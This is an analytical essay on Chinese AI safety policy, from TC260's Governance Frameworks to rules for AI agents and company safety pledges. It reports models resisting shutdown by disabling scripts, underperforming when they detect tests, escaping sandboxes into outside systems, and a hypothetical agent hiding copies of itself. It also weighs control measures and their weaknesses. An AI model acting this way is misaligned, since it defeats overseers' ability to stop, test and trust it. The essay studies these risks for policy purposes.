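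Sheehan and Singer list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse among the expansions in version 2.0. Version 1.0 already covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but the explanation in 2.0 was new. The committee warned of losing control over the *knowledge* of such weapons, which it worried terrorists could get through retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents while answering instead of relying only on what it learned in training.

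One proposed countermeasure was again to exclude sensitive data from training. This doesn't address the danger, because a model trained without any such data can still look up a paper on nerve agents and explain it. To prevent that, a developer would have to restrict what the model may retrieve or answer.

The treatment of open models has a similar gap. Sheehan and Singer call 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone can download. The committee warned that criminals could more easily train "malicious models" from them, and proposed stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to the next. But such assessment would not stop a criminal who deliberately removes a model's safeguards.

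### The cases of 2026

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, describes loss of control less as a future problem. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, as models learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves. It asks for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed people's foresight and control.

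In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. This could explain the leap of 2025, and it means the scenario does not require self-awareness.

A box in the main text describes behavior that the committee takes from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when users told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could go on with the task.
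- Some recognized that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
- Some broke out of isolation and into real outside systems in order to raise their test scores.

TC260 names no companies, but the last case closely resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee concludes that such behavior creates new problems for controllability, people's ability to interrupt a system, and the validity of safety tests. The third problem undermines much of the rest, because regulators can't rely on tests that models recognize.

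Loss of control now appears in all three of the Framework's risk classes. Deceiving testers and refusing instructions are *inherent* risks, which come from the technology. An agent that decides to attack a network while pursuing a legitimate task is an *application* risk. AI escaping human control altogether is a *secondary* risk, a class that TC260 added in version 2.0. That class mostly covers wider social effects. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, gave job losses, energy use and threats to education as examples.

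A single runaway agent could pass through all three classes. It might hide its abilities in a test, then break into other companies' servers, and end up beyond anyone's control. The classification helps engineers because they can look for the first stage without settling arguments about the last. But the committee gives each class its own countermeasures, so someone still has to monitor how one stage leads to the next.

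Version 3.0 also names the largest harms more directly. Its general principles call for studying agreed norms for dealing with AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). In version 1.0, the first numbered principle promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The equivalent sentence in 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development (人类生存发展). These are the plainest references to catastrophe in the Framework's principles, and neither mentions people-centered AI or AI for good.

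The South Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* ("China's chilling AI risk warning"; OhmyNews, 2026) found that 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks familiar from the American debate. It also found many items that American documents lack, including threats to national ideology, the loss of cultural diversity and the limits that carbon neutrality imposes. The committee can hardly be accused of ignoring catastrophic risks, but the list is so long that it is hard to tell how much weight the committee gives them.

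| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan | Opening paragraph, as the basis for the document | Linked through the Global AI Governance Initiative | Preface, in the new wording, beside a separate principle of controllability |
| Loss of control | AI may one day acquire resources, replicate and seek power | A sudden leap in intelligence comes first | Self-improvement has begun, and some models have resisted shutdown |
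| Mass harm through misuse | Non-experts may be able to make weapons | Terrorists may retrieve weapons knowledge | Norms for "catastrophic risks", prevention of malicious use |
| Main measures | Exclude weapons data, trace end use | Circuit breakers, human final decision, five risk grades | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response, controls on agents |

### Innovation first, safety first

The ranking of safety against the benefits of AI hardly changed between versions 1.0 and 3.0. One sentence in the principles of 3.0 contains three rankings: development and *anquan* carry equal weight, innovation is the "first priority" (第一要务), and preventing risk is both the starting point and the goal. Version 1.0 had the same three elements, although its English translation reduced the second to "Prioritize the innovative development of AI". Hu Jintao used the term 第一要务 for development in 2007.

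Taken literally, the three rankings conflict. The most charitable reading depends on another phrase in 3.0, the "bottom line" of safety (安全底线), which regulators must strictly guard. On this reading, regulators would first rule out anything below the line, however useful, and then promote innovation as hard as they could among the systems that remained. A profitable model that resisted shutdown could fall below the line.

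Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, takes a looser approach in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). He says there is no fixed balance between safety and innovation, and that the level of protection should match the level of risk people identify along the way. He adds that innovation without safety could become destructive. His approach suits ordinary products, which can fail a few times while engineers improve them, and 3.0 explicitly gives new technology room for error. It works less well for a catastrophe, because people would identify the risk only as the damage occurred.

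Wen also describes 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow. Whoever applies the document therefore has to decide where the bottom line is.

### One sentence of the preface

The preface to 3.0 puts the slogan and controllability in a single sentence. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the release, repeats most of it. The sentence has five parts:

1. TC260 upholds (秉持) the idea (理念) of people-centered AI, for the positive and for good.
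2. It adheres to and practices (坚持和践行) the guiding principle (指导原则) of strengthening risk awareness and ensuring that AI is safe and controllable.
3. It continues the Framework's core logic of classifying risks, countering them with technology and governing them comprehensively.
4. It updates the classification and adjusts the measures.
5. It hopes in this way to build a practical consensus on preventing AI risks.

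The first part of the sentence doesn't mention risk and could be removed without changing any other words. The second part introduces risk and sets a condition that AI has to meet, and the remaining parts describe the work this requires. Without the second part, the committee would still have risks to classify, but the sentence would contain no standard for judging whether a system is acceptable.

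The choice of verbs and nouns supports the same reading, since one upholds an idea but practices a guiding principle. The two halves of the Chinese sentence are parallel, with no word like "therefore" between them, so the grammar doesn't make controllability a consequence of being people-centered.

The warning about self-improving AI comes one paragraph earlier. Its word for control, 掌控, shares the character 控 with "controllable" (可控) and "loss of control" (失控), which links the warning to the second part of the sentence. The committee's stated reasons for writing a new version are also all about technology: agents that carry out tasks, automated cyberattacks, the spread of digital risks into the physical world, and self-improvement.

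A change in wording between versions supports this reading. TC260 used the older phrase, "AI for good", in 2024 and had adopted "for the positive and for good" by 2026, two months after Xi used it in Shanghai. The risk content also changed a great deal over the same period, but none of those changes is visibly connected to the new wording.

TC260 doesn't argue that AI has to be controllable because it exists for people. A defender of the slogan could reply that the connection is too obvious to spell out, and that official Chinese documents put the most general idea first so that readers will understand the rest in light of it. This is possible, but Chen needed an argument to make the connection in *People's Daily*, where he derived human control from the primacy of the human person.

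The principle on loss of control is further evidence against the defender's view. It calls for action against agents whose behavior gets out of control and for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It ends by demanding that AI always remain under human control. The principle therefore meets most of the four-part test, since it names a harm, sets out a duty and includes a bottom line that suggests a ranking. Its only stated aims are trustworthy applications worldwide and safety itself, and it mentions neither "people-centered" nor "AI for good".

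Diplomats connect the two more closely. On 15 September 2026, the day after the release, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered questions about warnings from American AI researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he said that AI's "incredible speed" made it more important to develop AI for the positive and for good, calibrate regulation, and promptly strengthen safeguards against loss of control. The slogan is at least part of his response to a danger, but he lists it separately from the safeguards meant to prevent that danger.

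### Risk grades and rules for agents

The Framework's risk grades and controls on agents come closest to working rules. According to SESEC, version 2.0 introduced five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on what people use the AI for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Version 3.0 keeps these three factors and calls for regulators to match their measures to the grade.

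Much depends on how regulators combine the factors, as two hypothetical systems scored from 1 to 5 on each factor illustrate. A chatbot that advises patients across the country gets 2 for intelligence, 4 for sensitivity of use and 5 for scale. A research agent used in one laboratory gets 5 for intelligence, 2 for sensitivity of use and 1 for scale.

- Averaging gives the chatbot 11/3, or about 3.7, and the agent 8/3, or about 2.7.
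- Taking the highest score gives both systems 5.

If the grade were an average, the regulator would watch the chatbot more closely than the agent, even though the agent is far more likely to escape. The harm from a faulty product grows with its number of users, but loss of control could begin with a system that has no customers, so scale is a poor guide to that risk. A grading system meant to catch catastrophic risk would have to raise the grade for high intelligence alone.

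Ten days after releasing 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard on the grades in the appendix. Sheehan and Singer found the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and noted that the committee expects regulators in each sector to adapt it. General-purpose models, however, do not obviously belong to any sector.

The appendix on agents in 3.0 starts from what a system can do. OhmyNews compares it to personnel management, with rules from hiring to retirement. Each agent receives its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. A person must approve high-risk operations. When operators retire an agent, they revoke its credentials and stop any processes it left running.

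These rules would hinder the research agent imagined earlier, which hid copies of itself. It might lack permission to write to other machines, and a person would have to approve any request for that permission. A copy without a registered identity would stand out, and the cleanup at retirement would include a search for such copies. None of these measures requires anyone to know the agent's goals or whether its values are good, which is an advantage over methods that depend on alignment.

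An agent might remove the rules, a weakness they share with Sun and Wang's decay function. The committee's own box describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts and broke out of isolation. Human approval can also become a formality for an employee who approves two hundred requests a day. Still, the appendix turns "AI under human control" from a wish into tasks that an inspector could check.

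OhmyNews goes beyond the evidence in concluding that China has redefined the agent from a tool to an actor working inside an organization. A company can give a forklift a serial number and a restricted area and still regard it as a tool. But the rules are based on the assumption that an agent may do things nobody asked for, unlike most official explanations of "AI for good".

### What "control" means

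Readers of these documents disagree about what Chinese officials want to control. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, discusses this in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's July 2026 speech. She too finds "controllable" ambiguous, but she reads "loss of control", which Xi also used, more narrowly, as AI systems going wrong. She is unsure, though, whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way international safety researchers do.

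The Framework uses "control" in several senses, and one can tell them apart by asking what would count as losing it.

| What people control | How they could lose it | Response in the Framework |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system's operation | A model disables its own shutdown script | Circuit breakers, limited permissions |
| Dangerous knowledge | A terrorist retrieves a recipe for a pathogen | Keep weapons data out of training |
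| Information | A model produces content that the law forbids | Detect and regulate outputs |
| Technology supply | Another country cuts off chips or software | Track the supply chain and its weaknesses |
| Their own judgment | People stop learning and deciding for themselves | Human final decision |

The first row covers loss of control in the sense safety researchers use. Version 3.0 lists "operational controllability" next to the ability to interrupt a system, which is fairly clear evidence that the committee shares the concern. TC260 also names insufficient alignment during training as a reason models fail to internalize safety rules. This evidence partly answers Arcesati's question, but only for the experts who wrote the Framework, and the leadership's views may differ.

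"Alignment" also has a second meaning in the document. Under data risks, the committee warns that unsuitable training data can disturb the alignment of a model's values and lead it to output illegal information, which in China includes political content that the authorities forbid. A well-aligned model in this sense both shuts down when told to and avoids forbidden topics. The techniques may overlap, but a laboratory could be excellent at making models avoid forbidden topics and still be poor at making them shut down on command.

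The row on supply is the hardest to reconcile with the others. In both 1.0 and 3.0, TC260 lists foreign export controls as an *inherent* safety risk of AI. A chip cutoff might badly damage a company, but it isn't a property of the technology, and it could even slow the development of dangerous systems. OhmyNews interprets the whole document through this item. It argues that for Americans the danger is technology escaping from human beings, while for China it is technology escaping the order of state and society, with American export controls as one of the causes. That contrast fits the items on supply and ideology, but not the box about shutdown scripts, which an American safety researcher could have written.

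Sheehan and Singer write that one of the Party's fears is that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". This link between human control and Party control gives an authoritarian government a selfish reason to take the danger seriously, which may be more reliable than a moral one.

The interests diverge over who checks the controls. A shutdown switch that only a ministry could operate would serve both. Independent inspectors would make a dangerous mistake easier to catch, but they would also have power that the Party might not want to share. In 3.0, TC260 complains that companies design the safety mechanisms of closed models themselves and that outsiders find these mechanisms hard to audit. The complaint is reasonable, but it is about companies, and outsiders would have the same difficulty auditing a state agency that used a closed model badly.

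Sheehan and Singer think the Framework mainly addresses a domestic audience. The CAC presented version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version led to Chinese technical standards. Sheehan and Singer acknowledge that both versions came with official English translations. If they are right, the passages on loss of control are not there just to impress foreigners. They also note that political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they expect this to continue. The committee can list machine takeover alongside nearly thirty other risks without changing which ones regulators act on first.

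The last row in the table comes from a separate source, Arcesati's account of an essay that the Party's top theory journal published the day before Xi's speech. She takes the essay as a sign that the Party is moving toward a wider definition of human control, one that includes preserving people's judgment, their standing as subjects and their power. She contrasts this with the Western focus on existential risk from superintelligence.

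The contrast is weaker than it looks. A government could reach a point where every official signs whatever an AI system recommends, because the system is usually right and nobody remembers how to do the analysis. The off switch would still work, but no one would dare to press it. People would have lost control of their society without any machine seizing it, and if the loss were permanent, it would be a catastrophe in the sense used here. Version 2.0 raises a milder form of this worry when it warns that reliance on AI could erode independent learning, research and creative capacity.

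The wider definition also connects loss of control more closely to the "people-centered" slogan. An engineer can explain why a shutdown script must work without any theory of what people are for, but explaining why people should keep making decisions that a machine would make better requires something like the human-primacy reading of "people-centered". The wider definition is also easy to weaken, because "preserving human judgment" could mean anything from keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons to asking schoolchildren to write their own essays.

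Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, attributes the growing attention to the subject to the progress of Chinese models in the same DigiChina collection. In her view, while Chinese models lagged behind America's, decision makers in China thought safety flaws in general-purpose models were a distant problem and that regulating particular applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, she argues, leaders have more reason to address the dangers and more to gain abroad from being seen to do so. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

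Her account works better for leaders than for TC260. The committee wrote its takeover scenario in September 2024, nearly two years before the speech Lu was discussing. This order suggests that concern moved upward from technical experts to leaders, or at least that the experts had already put the risk into words when leaders needed to talk about it.

Officials who deal with the technology now use those words for specific events. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a fuller version of the Reuters report, reports that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on 1 September about frontier models that bypass their test environments and attack real systems outside them. His warning concerned the models' behavior, not imported chips or forbidden content. The article says Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable. It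 also quotes Brian Tse, the head of the safety research group Concordia AI, as saying that Chinese and American experts largely agree about AI's risks but differ over how to frame and prioritize them.

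## Rules, standards and company commitments

The AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding, so a Chinese company could ignore its passages on loss of control without breaking a rule. Whether "people-centered" and "AI for good" create any duties depends on other texts and how those texts are enforced.

### From principle to binding rule

Chinese AI policy has roughly five levels of legal force.

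| Level | What it contains | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | An aim, such as people-centered AI | Nobody, as far as companies are concerned |
| Guidance | Advice on how to pursue the aim | Nobody directly, though regulators may consult it |
| Recommended standard | Requirements precise enough to test | Whoever cites the standard in a contract or rule |
| Mandatory standard | Requirements that every product in its scope must meet | Market regulators and sector regulators |
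| Binding rule | Duties and prohibitions | The responsible regulator, which for most online AI services is the CAC |

Much of the guidance comes from TC260. In a draft of January 2026, TC260 described its "practice guides" as technical documents that publicize standards and help people apply them. Industry associations also write voluntary standards. The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) was published and took effect on 10 October 2025, but companies are not legally required to adopt it.

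Mandatory standards are much stronger, because China's Standardization Law forbids companies from selling products or providing services that don't meet them. Under the binding rules on AI, companies register their algorithms and undergo safety assessments, and regulators run campaigns against particular abuses. These are the main tools named in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

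A text with little legal force can still matter. Regulators may use Framework 3.0 as a benchmark, and Wen Yuheng added in a state television interview, reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that companies that follow it may win customers' trust. Ministries also issue "opinions" (意见) to tell lower officials what to work on, and these can lead to rules later.

These are the main instruments of the past two years:

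| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Main harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry safety commitments | December 2024, extended July 2025 | Voluntary promise | Unsafe models and data, misuse of frontier AI |
| AI ethics review measures | April 2026, on trial | Duty to carry out reviews | Harm to people, unfairness, uncontrollable systems |
| Policy on AI agents | 8 May 2026 | Government policy without the force of law | Privacy leaks, unauthorized actions, loss of control |
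| Ethics-Safety Guidelines 1.0 | 19 May 2026 | Guidance | Weakened human control, disorder, discrimination, dependence |
| Rules on human-like interaction services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Binding rule | Emotional dependence on AI companions |
| Agent-safety standard | In drafting, September 2026 | Mandatory once issued | Unsafe behavior by agents |

### Human leadership over AI

TC260 published the Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications 1.0 less than a month after closing public consultation on them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026), the draft listed the weakening of human control among the main risks. The committee wrote in the final version, Jiang and Shi report, that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans". It said people should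 keep the ability to judge, supervise, intervene and correct at key stages, so that AI does not take over too many of their decisions.

TC260 also issued an official interpretation, available in English as SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026). It lists nine principles. "People-centered" and "AI for good" both appear under the first, on human wellbeing, and human control is the seventh. But in the practical part of the interpretation, control comes first among the minimum requirements, ahead of preventing data misuse and paying attention to vulnerable groups.

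The committee then divides the work by role. Service providers should let people opt out and set up emergency intervention. Developers should keep systems controllable and traceable, and avoid focusing solely on metrics. The advice about metrics could apply to a chatbot company trying to increase screen time, but it also fits the models in Framework 3.0 that broke out of isolation to raise their test scores.

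The Guidelines' ranking of safety is harder to establish. The second principle is "Life Above All Else", yet SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) finds that the document gives the highest priority to national interest and social order, followed by individual wellbeing. The two rankings usually agree, since an epidemic, for example, is bad for both life and order. They can conflict if an engineer wants to tell the public that a popular model gives good advice on making pathogens, because the warning could save lives but also cause a panic.

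The Guidelines create no new rules, as SESEC notes. They draw on existing law and common industry practice, partly to help small companies avoid legal trouble. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft them, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Companies that build AI know which controls are practical, but they have little reason to write a limit that would stop their own best model.

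Another weakness of the Guidelines is their scope. They deal with AI *applications*. They include "algorithm iteration" in developers' work, but may not cover a research agent that a laboratory runs only on its own servers.

### The policy on agents

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued the policy on agents jointly with China's economic planner and its industry ministry. The policy defines an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out tasks by itself. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official said that agents' high autonomy and wide permissions had brought risks of privacy leaks, unauthorized operations and 行为失控 ("behavioral loss of control"). The Standard also reports that the policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

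Readers of the official English-language press could easily have missed this, because *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents*, a Science and Technology Daily article (Tang, 2026), gives the same list of risks but ends it with "behavioral malfunction". That term suggests an agent that has stopped working properly and might just freeze, whereas an agent out of control might keep working very well at something nobody wants.

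The slogan comes closer to setting a limit here than in the Guidelines. The CAC official named four concerns that guided the drafting, and put "people-centered" and "AI for good" under "holding firmly to security bottom lines". In the same sentence, the official promised clear red lines and said that safety and controllability should run through development, deployment and promotion. The policy's own basic principles, published in Chinese and English by the China newsletter Sinocism, list safety and controllability first and do not include the slogan.

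The legal obligations are weaker than this language suggests. The Standard reports that developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behavior by agents. In the text that Sinocism published, those four verbs appear in a paragraph about better software tools, in a chapter on laying the foundations for the industry. The paragraph calls for developing tools that detect abnormal behavior, but it sets no deadline and does not require a company without such tools to keep its agent off the market.

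*The month in 5 bytes* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Hogan Lovells, confirms that the policy is not legally binding. It adds that the three agencies propose strong regulation in high-risk sectors and industry self-regulation in the rest. This makes sense for an agent that prescribes medicine, but one that writes software for a games company would probably fall under self-regulation, however capable it was and whatever machines it could reach. Singapore's guidance on agents, which is also non-binding, avoids this problem. As Hogan Lovells describes it, organizations in any industry should consider how autonomous an agent is and whether its actions can be reversed.

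Some binding law already applies to agents. Cullen International's *The rise of AI agents in China* (2026) calls China the first country to regulate agents specifically, and cites amendments to the Cybersecurity Law and a series of new regulations and binding standards. However, many of the standards apply only to one province, city or high-tech zone, so an agent could move outside the area a standard covers by copying itself to a server in another province.

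A national standard would close that gap. The agencies' policy supports mandatory standards in fields such as health care, transport, media and public security. The Standard reports that by September 2026 China had begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety in general. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said it would be the first of its kind in the world. The draft could still lose its strictest clauses before the standard takes effect.

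### From "people-centered" to the user's final decision

The most specific right in the agent policy belongs to the user. The agencies distinguish between decisions only the user may make, those an agent makes with the user's authorization, and those an agent makes autonomously. According to Hogan Lovells, users must be able to learn about the autonomous decisions and keep ultimate control over them.

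Suppose a woman asks the agent on her phone to book a trip to Chengdu for under 3,000 yuan. Taking out a loan for a better hotel might be a decision for her alone. She has authorized the agent to book a room within the budget. The agent decides by itself which websites to search and which hotels to leave out, and under the policy she should be able to find out about these choices and change them.

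The argument from the slogan to this right has five steps:

1. Machines exist for people, so people come first.
2. Humans should therefore have leadership over AI applications.
3. A person cannot lead an agent without knowing what it decides on its own, so she has to be told.
4. Knowing is useless if she can't change anything, so she must have the final decision.
5. Companies must therefore build agents that report their decisions and obey when a user overrules them.

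The argument starts by reading "people-centered" as human primacy. The second step comes from the Guidelines, and the right to know and the right to decide come from the agent policy. The last step needs a standard that an inspector can apply. No single official text sets out the whole argument, but it is consistent with the slogan's meaning. It is the best example in Chinese AI policy of "people-centered" leading toward a definite duty.

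However, the policy refers to the *user* where the Guidelines refer to humans. Like human control in general, the user's right to make the final decision does not rule out misuse, since a terrorist can be a user too. It also does not protect people who never chose to use the agent but would be harmed by its actions. To protect them, someone other than the user must be able to stop the agent, and the agent must sometimes refuse an order.

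The user's right to overrule an agent's decisions is weaker still against a system that evades oversight. To overrule a decision, the user has to find out about it in time and understand it, and the agent then has to obey. If a research agent hides copies of itself, the user doesn't find out about that decision and so can't overrule it.

A right to stop an AI system also doesn't guarantee that the system will obey. CAICT cites experiments by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests despite instructions to allow it. The setting was artificial and o3 is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how the agents on people's phones behave.

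The mandatory standard could supply some of that power by requiring tests. Suppose it demanded that an agent stop on command in ten trials out of ten, and that a faulty agent ignored 7 percent of commands at random. The chance that this agent would pass is

0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

so the test would miss the fault nearly half the time. With a hundred trials, the chance of passing falls below one in a thousand. More trials would not help against an agent that recognizes tests, which CAICT says researchers have observed in large reasoning models and in agents with memory.

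Against such a system, the narrow permissions in Framework 3.0 would help more than the user's veto. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, highlights how much of the agent policy deals with behavioral controls, traceability and human oversight. It attributes this more to a fear that autonomous agents will have systemic effects on society than to a fear that AI will become "too smart". If so, the drafters were worried about more than runaway agents, and giving the user the final decision addresses that broader concern.

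### What companies promise and publish

Chinese companies have made promises too. In December 2024, CAICT published the AI Safety Commitments through an industry alliance, and 22 companies had signed them by the time of its 2026 report. An extended version, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, added material on international cooperation and on preventing risks from frontier AI (the most advanced systems). *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (IT之家, 2025) includes the full text in Chinese and English.

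The preamble ends with the slogan, presented as a goal for how people apply AI. Seven commitments follow. Companies promise to appoint someone responsible for safety, have specialists attack each model before release to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), protect data and infrastructure, and tell the public about their models' limits.

The sixth commitment covers the most serious risks. It commits companies to developing systems that embody "AI for good", assessing more carefully how people might abuse AI in frontier fields, and preventing its potential abuse in high-risk scenarios. The Global AI Governance Initiative also puts "AI for good" and dangerous misuse in the same proposal. The text does not mention loss of control, define "high-risk scenarios", or give a test result that would require a company to hold a model back. Companies choose their own risk baselines, which only have to fit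 "actual needs".

CAICT asks signatories to disclose what they have done. In July 2025, 18 companies did so, and CAICT published 43 of their typical practices, on subjects such as safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming and emergency response. Disclosure goes further than signing a statement, but an outsider cannot tell from the number of practices whether a particular model can help someone make a pathogen.

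In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, compared eight developers against the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI, under which companies set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk. It found published safety frameworks from all five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) but none from the three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud).

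The American frameworks include the kind of limits that were missing. In its framework, Meta says it will stop developing a model that can uniquely enable at least one complete catastrophic scenario. xAI's framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The Institute also criticized these frameworks, because most of the thresholds are in words and not clearly linked to particular tests, and because xAI's numbers do not correspond to any specific threat or trigger any specific safeguard. A company can publish a framework and ignore it, or test for severe risks and publish nothing. The result of five against none therefore reflects what outsiders can check and does not show how dangerous the Chinese models are.

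CAICT's report uses Alibaba as its example of a Chinese company that has drawn red lines. Alibaba's compliance checks cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. The report's example of a company with rules on frontier risk is OpenAI. The methods the report describes for catching deceptive models come from American and British groups.

In China, CAICT and more than 30 partners run a safety benchmark with over a million test items, built around legal red lines, data security and social ethics. The 2025 revision added a "frontier" category, but the results CAICT gives in the report are about how often models make things up, or hallucinate. Language models did so in more than 10 percent of outputs, and models that also handle images did so in more than 30 percent. Those rates matter a great deal to a hospital, but they don't measure whether a model would help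 a terrorist or resist shutdown.

Evidence on Chinese models' behavior has begun to come from abroad. The Standard reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (a sealed test environment) at the UK AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' questions about the incident. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so a promise Moonshot made in Shanghai would not bind people who run the model elsewhere.

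### Content first, or guidance first?

A critic of the Chinese approach can point out that the texts that mention loss of control are mostly guidance, while the binding ones deal with content and social harm. A public chatbot needs a safety assessment and registration before launch, and its output needs labels. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (May 2026) reported that the CAC had also made labels mandatory for AI-generated short videos. The rules on human-like interaction services deal with people who grow too attached to a machine.

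These binding rules change what companies do. *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (South China Morning Post, July 2026) reported that two of China's largest technology companies were withdrawing features as the rules on human-like services approached. There is no known case of a Chinese company withdrawing a model because it might escape control.

Existing rules cover part of this gap. Making a pathogen to kill people is a crime with or without an AI rule, and the Opinions of 2022 forbid research that endangers public or biological security. But Chinese law does not clearly require developers to test for such dangers and hold back a model that fails.

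The usual defense is that guidance in China often comes before regulation. Officials publish principles, watch how companies apply them, and make the workable parts compulsory. On this view, the guidance includes loss of control because binding rules on it will come next. The history of AI ethics review is a good test of this argument.

In March 2022, the Opinions told institutions working on AI to set up ethics committees. In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other departments published draft measures specifically for AI. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the draft as MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. By the center's account, companies and universities would have to set up or hire a committee to confirm that their technology does not endanger human lives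 or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. Ten departments issued the trial version in April 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) says that reviews should focus on human wellbeing, fairness, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy.

The defense is right about the direction, since a general statement about "tech for good" and ethics did grow into a procedure in which reviewers must consider controllability, among other things. But that took just over four years. At the same speed, the loss-of-control scenario that TC260 published in September 2024 would become part of a binding rule in late 2028, and the committee already thinks that AI has begun to improve itself. The procedure also only requires a review, often by a committee that the company itself has chosen. This is weaker than a rule against running a system that fails a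 shutdown test.

The agent standard may move faster, since drafting began within about two years of the scenario. A wider law could follow. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster progress on AI legislation.

Chinese authorities can act much more quickly when they want to. In 2023, companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and released several major products only after the rules took effect that August. Useful and profitable systems did wait for regulation in this case, but The Standard, which recounts it, does not say that officials gave "people-centered" or "AI for good" as their reason.

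The office that reviews foreign investment also acted quickly in April 2026, when it blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. China Policy reads this as a sign that Beijing treats agents as strategically sensitive. The order secured control over who owns the technology, which is one meaning of "controllable", but did not address whether users can stop an agent.

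Agents have not had to wait as chatbots did. When the CAC explained its policy in May, it said agents were already in large-scale use and cited the State Council's target of more than 70 percent adoption for agents and similar products by 2027. The policy promotes agents in 19 kinds of application, from scientific research to social governance, while the mandatory safety standard is still a draft.

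## Whether the framing turns attention to social benefit and order

Promoting agents while their safety standard is still a draft puts benefit ahead of safety, at least in time. The slogan may make that sequence seem natural by turning attention away from catastrophic risk. This redirection could happen in three ways:

- A speaker leaves the risk out of a discussion where it belongs.
- A speaker mentions the risk but gives far more weight to social benefit or public order.
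- Someone else raises the risk, and the speaker answers by talking about benefit.

The qualifier "where it belongs" matters because a speech about village clinics need not discuss runaway AI. A head of state's speech on how the world should govern AI is a fairer test of the framing.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave such a speech on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference and its high-level meeting on governance. The official English text has fifteen paragraphs between the opening greeting and the closing thanks. The table sorts them by main subject.

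| Main subject | Paragraphs | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and shared benefit | 5 | Past industrial revolutions, open innovation, China's economy, help for other countries, new pledges |
| Safety and control | 2 | Risk awareness and human control, China's own safety rules |
| Benefit and risk together | 3 | The questions AI poses, the slogan, the closing appeal |
| Cooperation and institutions | 2 | The UN's role, a new AI organization |
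| Cultural diversity | 1 | Respect among civilizations |
| Public order | 0 | |
| Welcome and farewell | 2 | |

Xi explicitly addressed the risk of losing human control of AI twice. In the second of his four recommendations, he asked countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control", and his call to "forestall loss of control" came near the end. He also asked twice for AI to be "controllable", a more ambiguous term.

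No paragraph is about public order. The closest is the passage on culture, where Xi says that AI should not undermine the uniqueness of different countries' cultures, a statement a government could cite against a foreign chatbot.

Five paragraphs stress benefit, two stress safety, and three mix the two. The split becomes eight to two if the mixed paragraphs count as benefit, or five to five if they count as safety. That choice is arbitrary. In one mixed paragraph, for example, Xi praises the "enormous power" of intelligent technologies and then asks four questions: how to get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms help make decisions, how to handle ethical challenges, and how to bring AI to everyone when the divide keeps widening.

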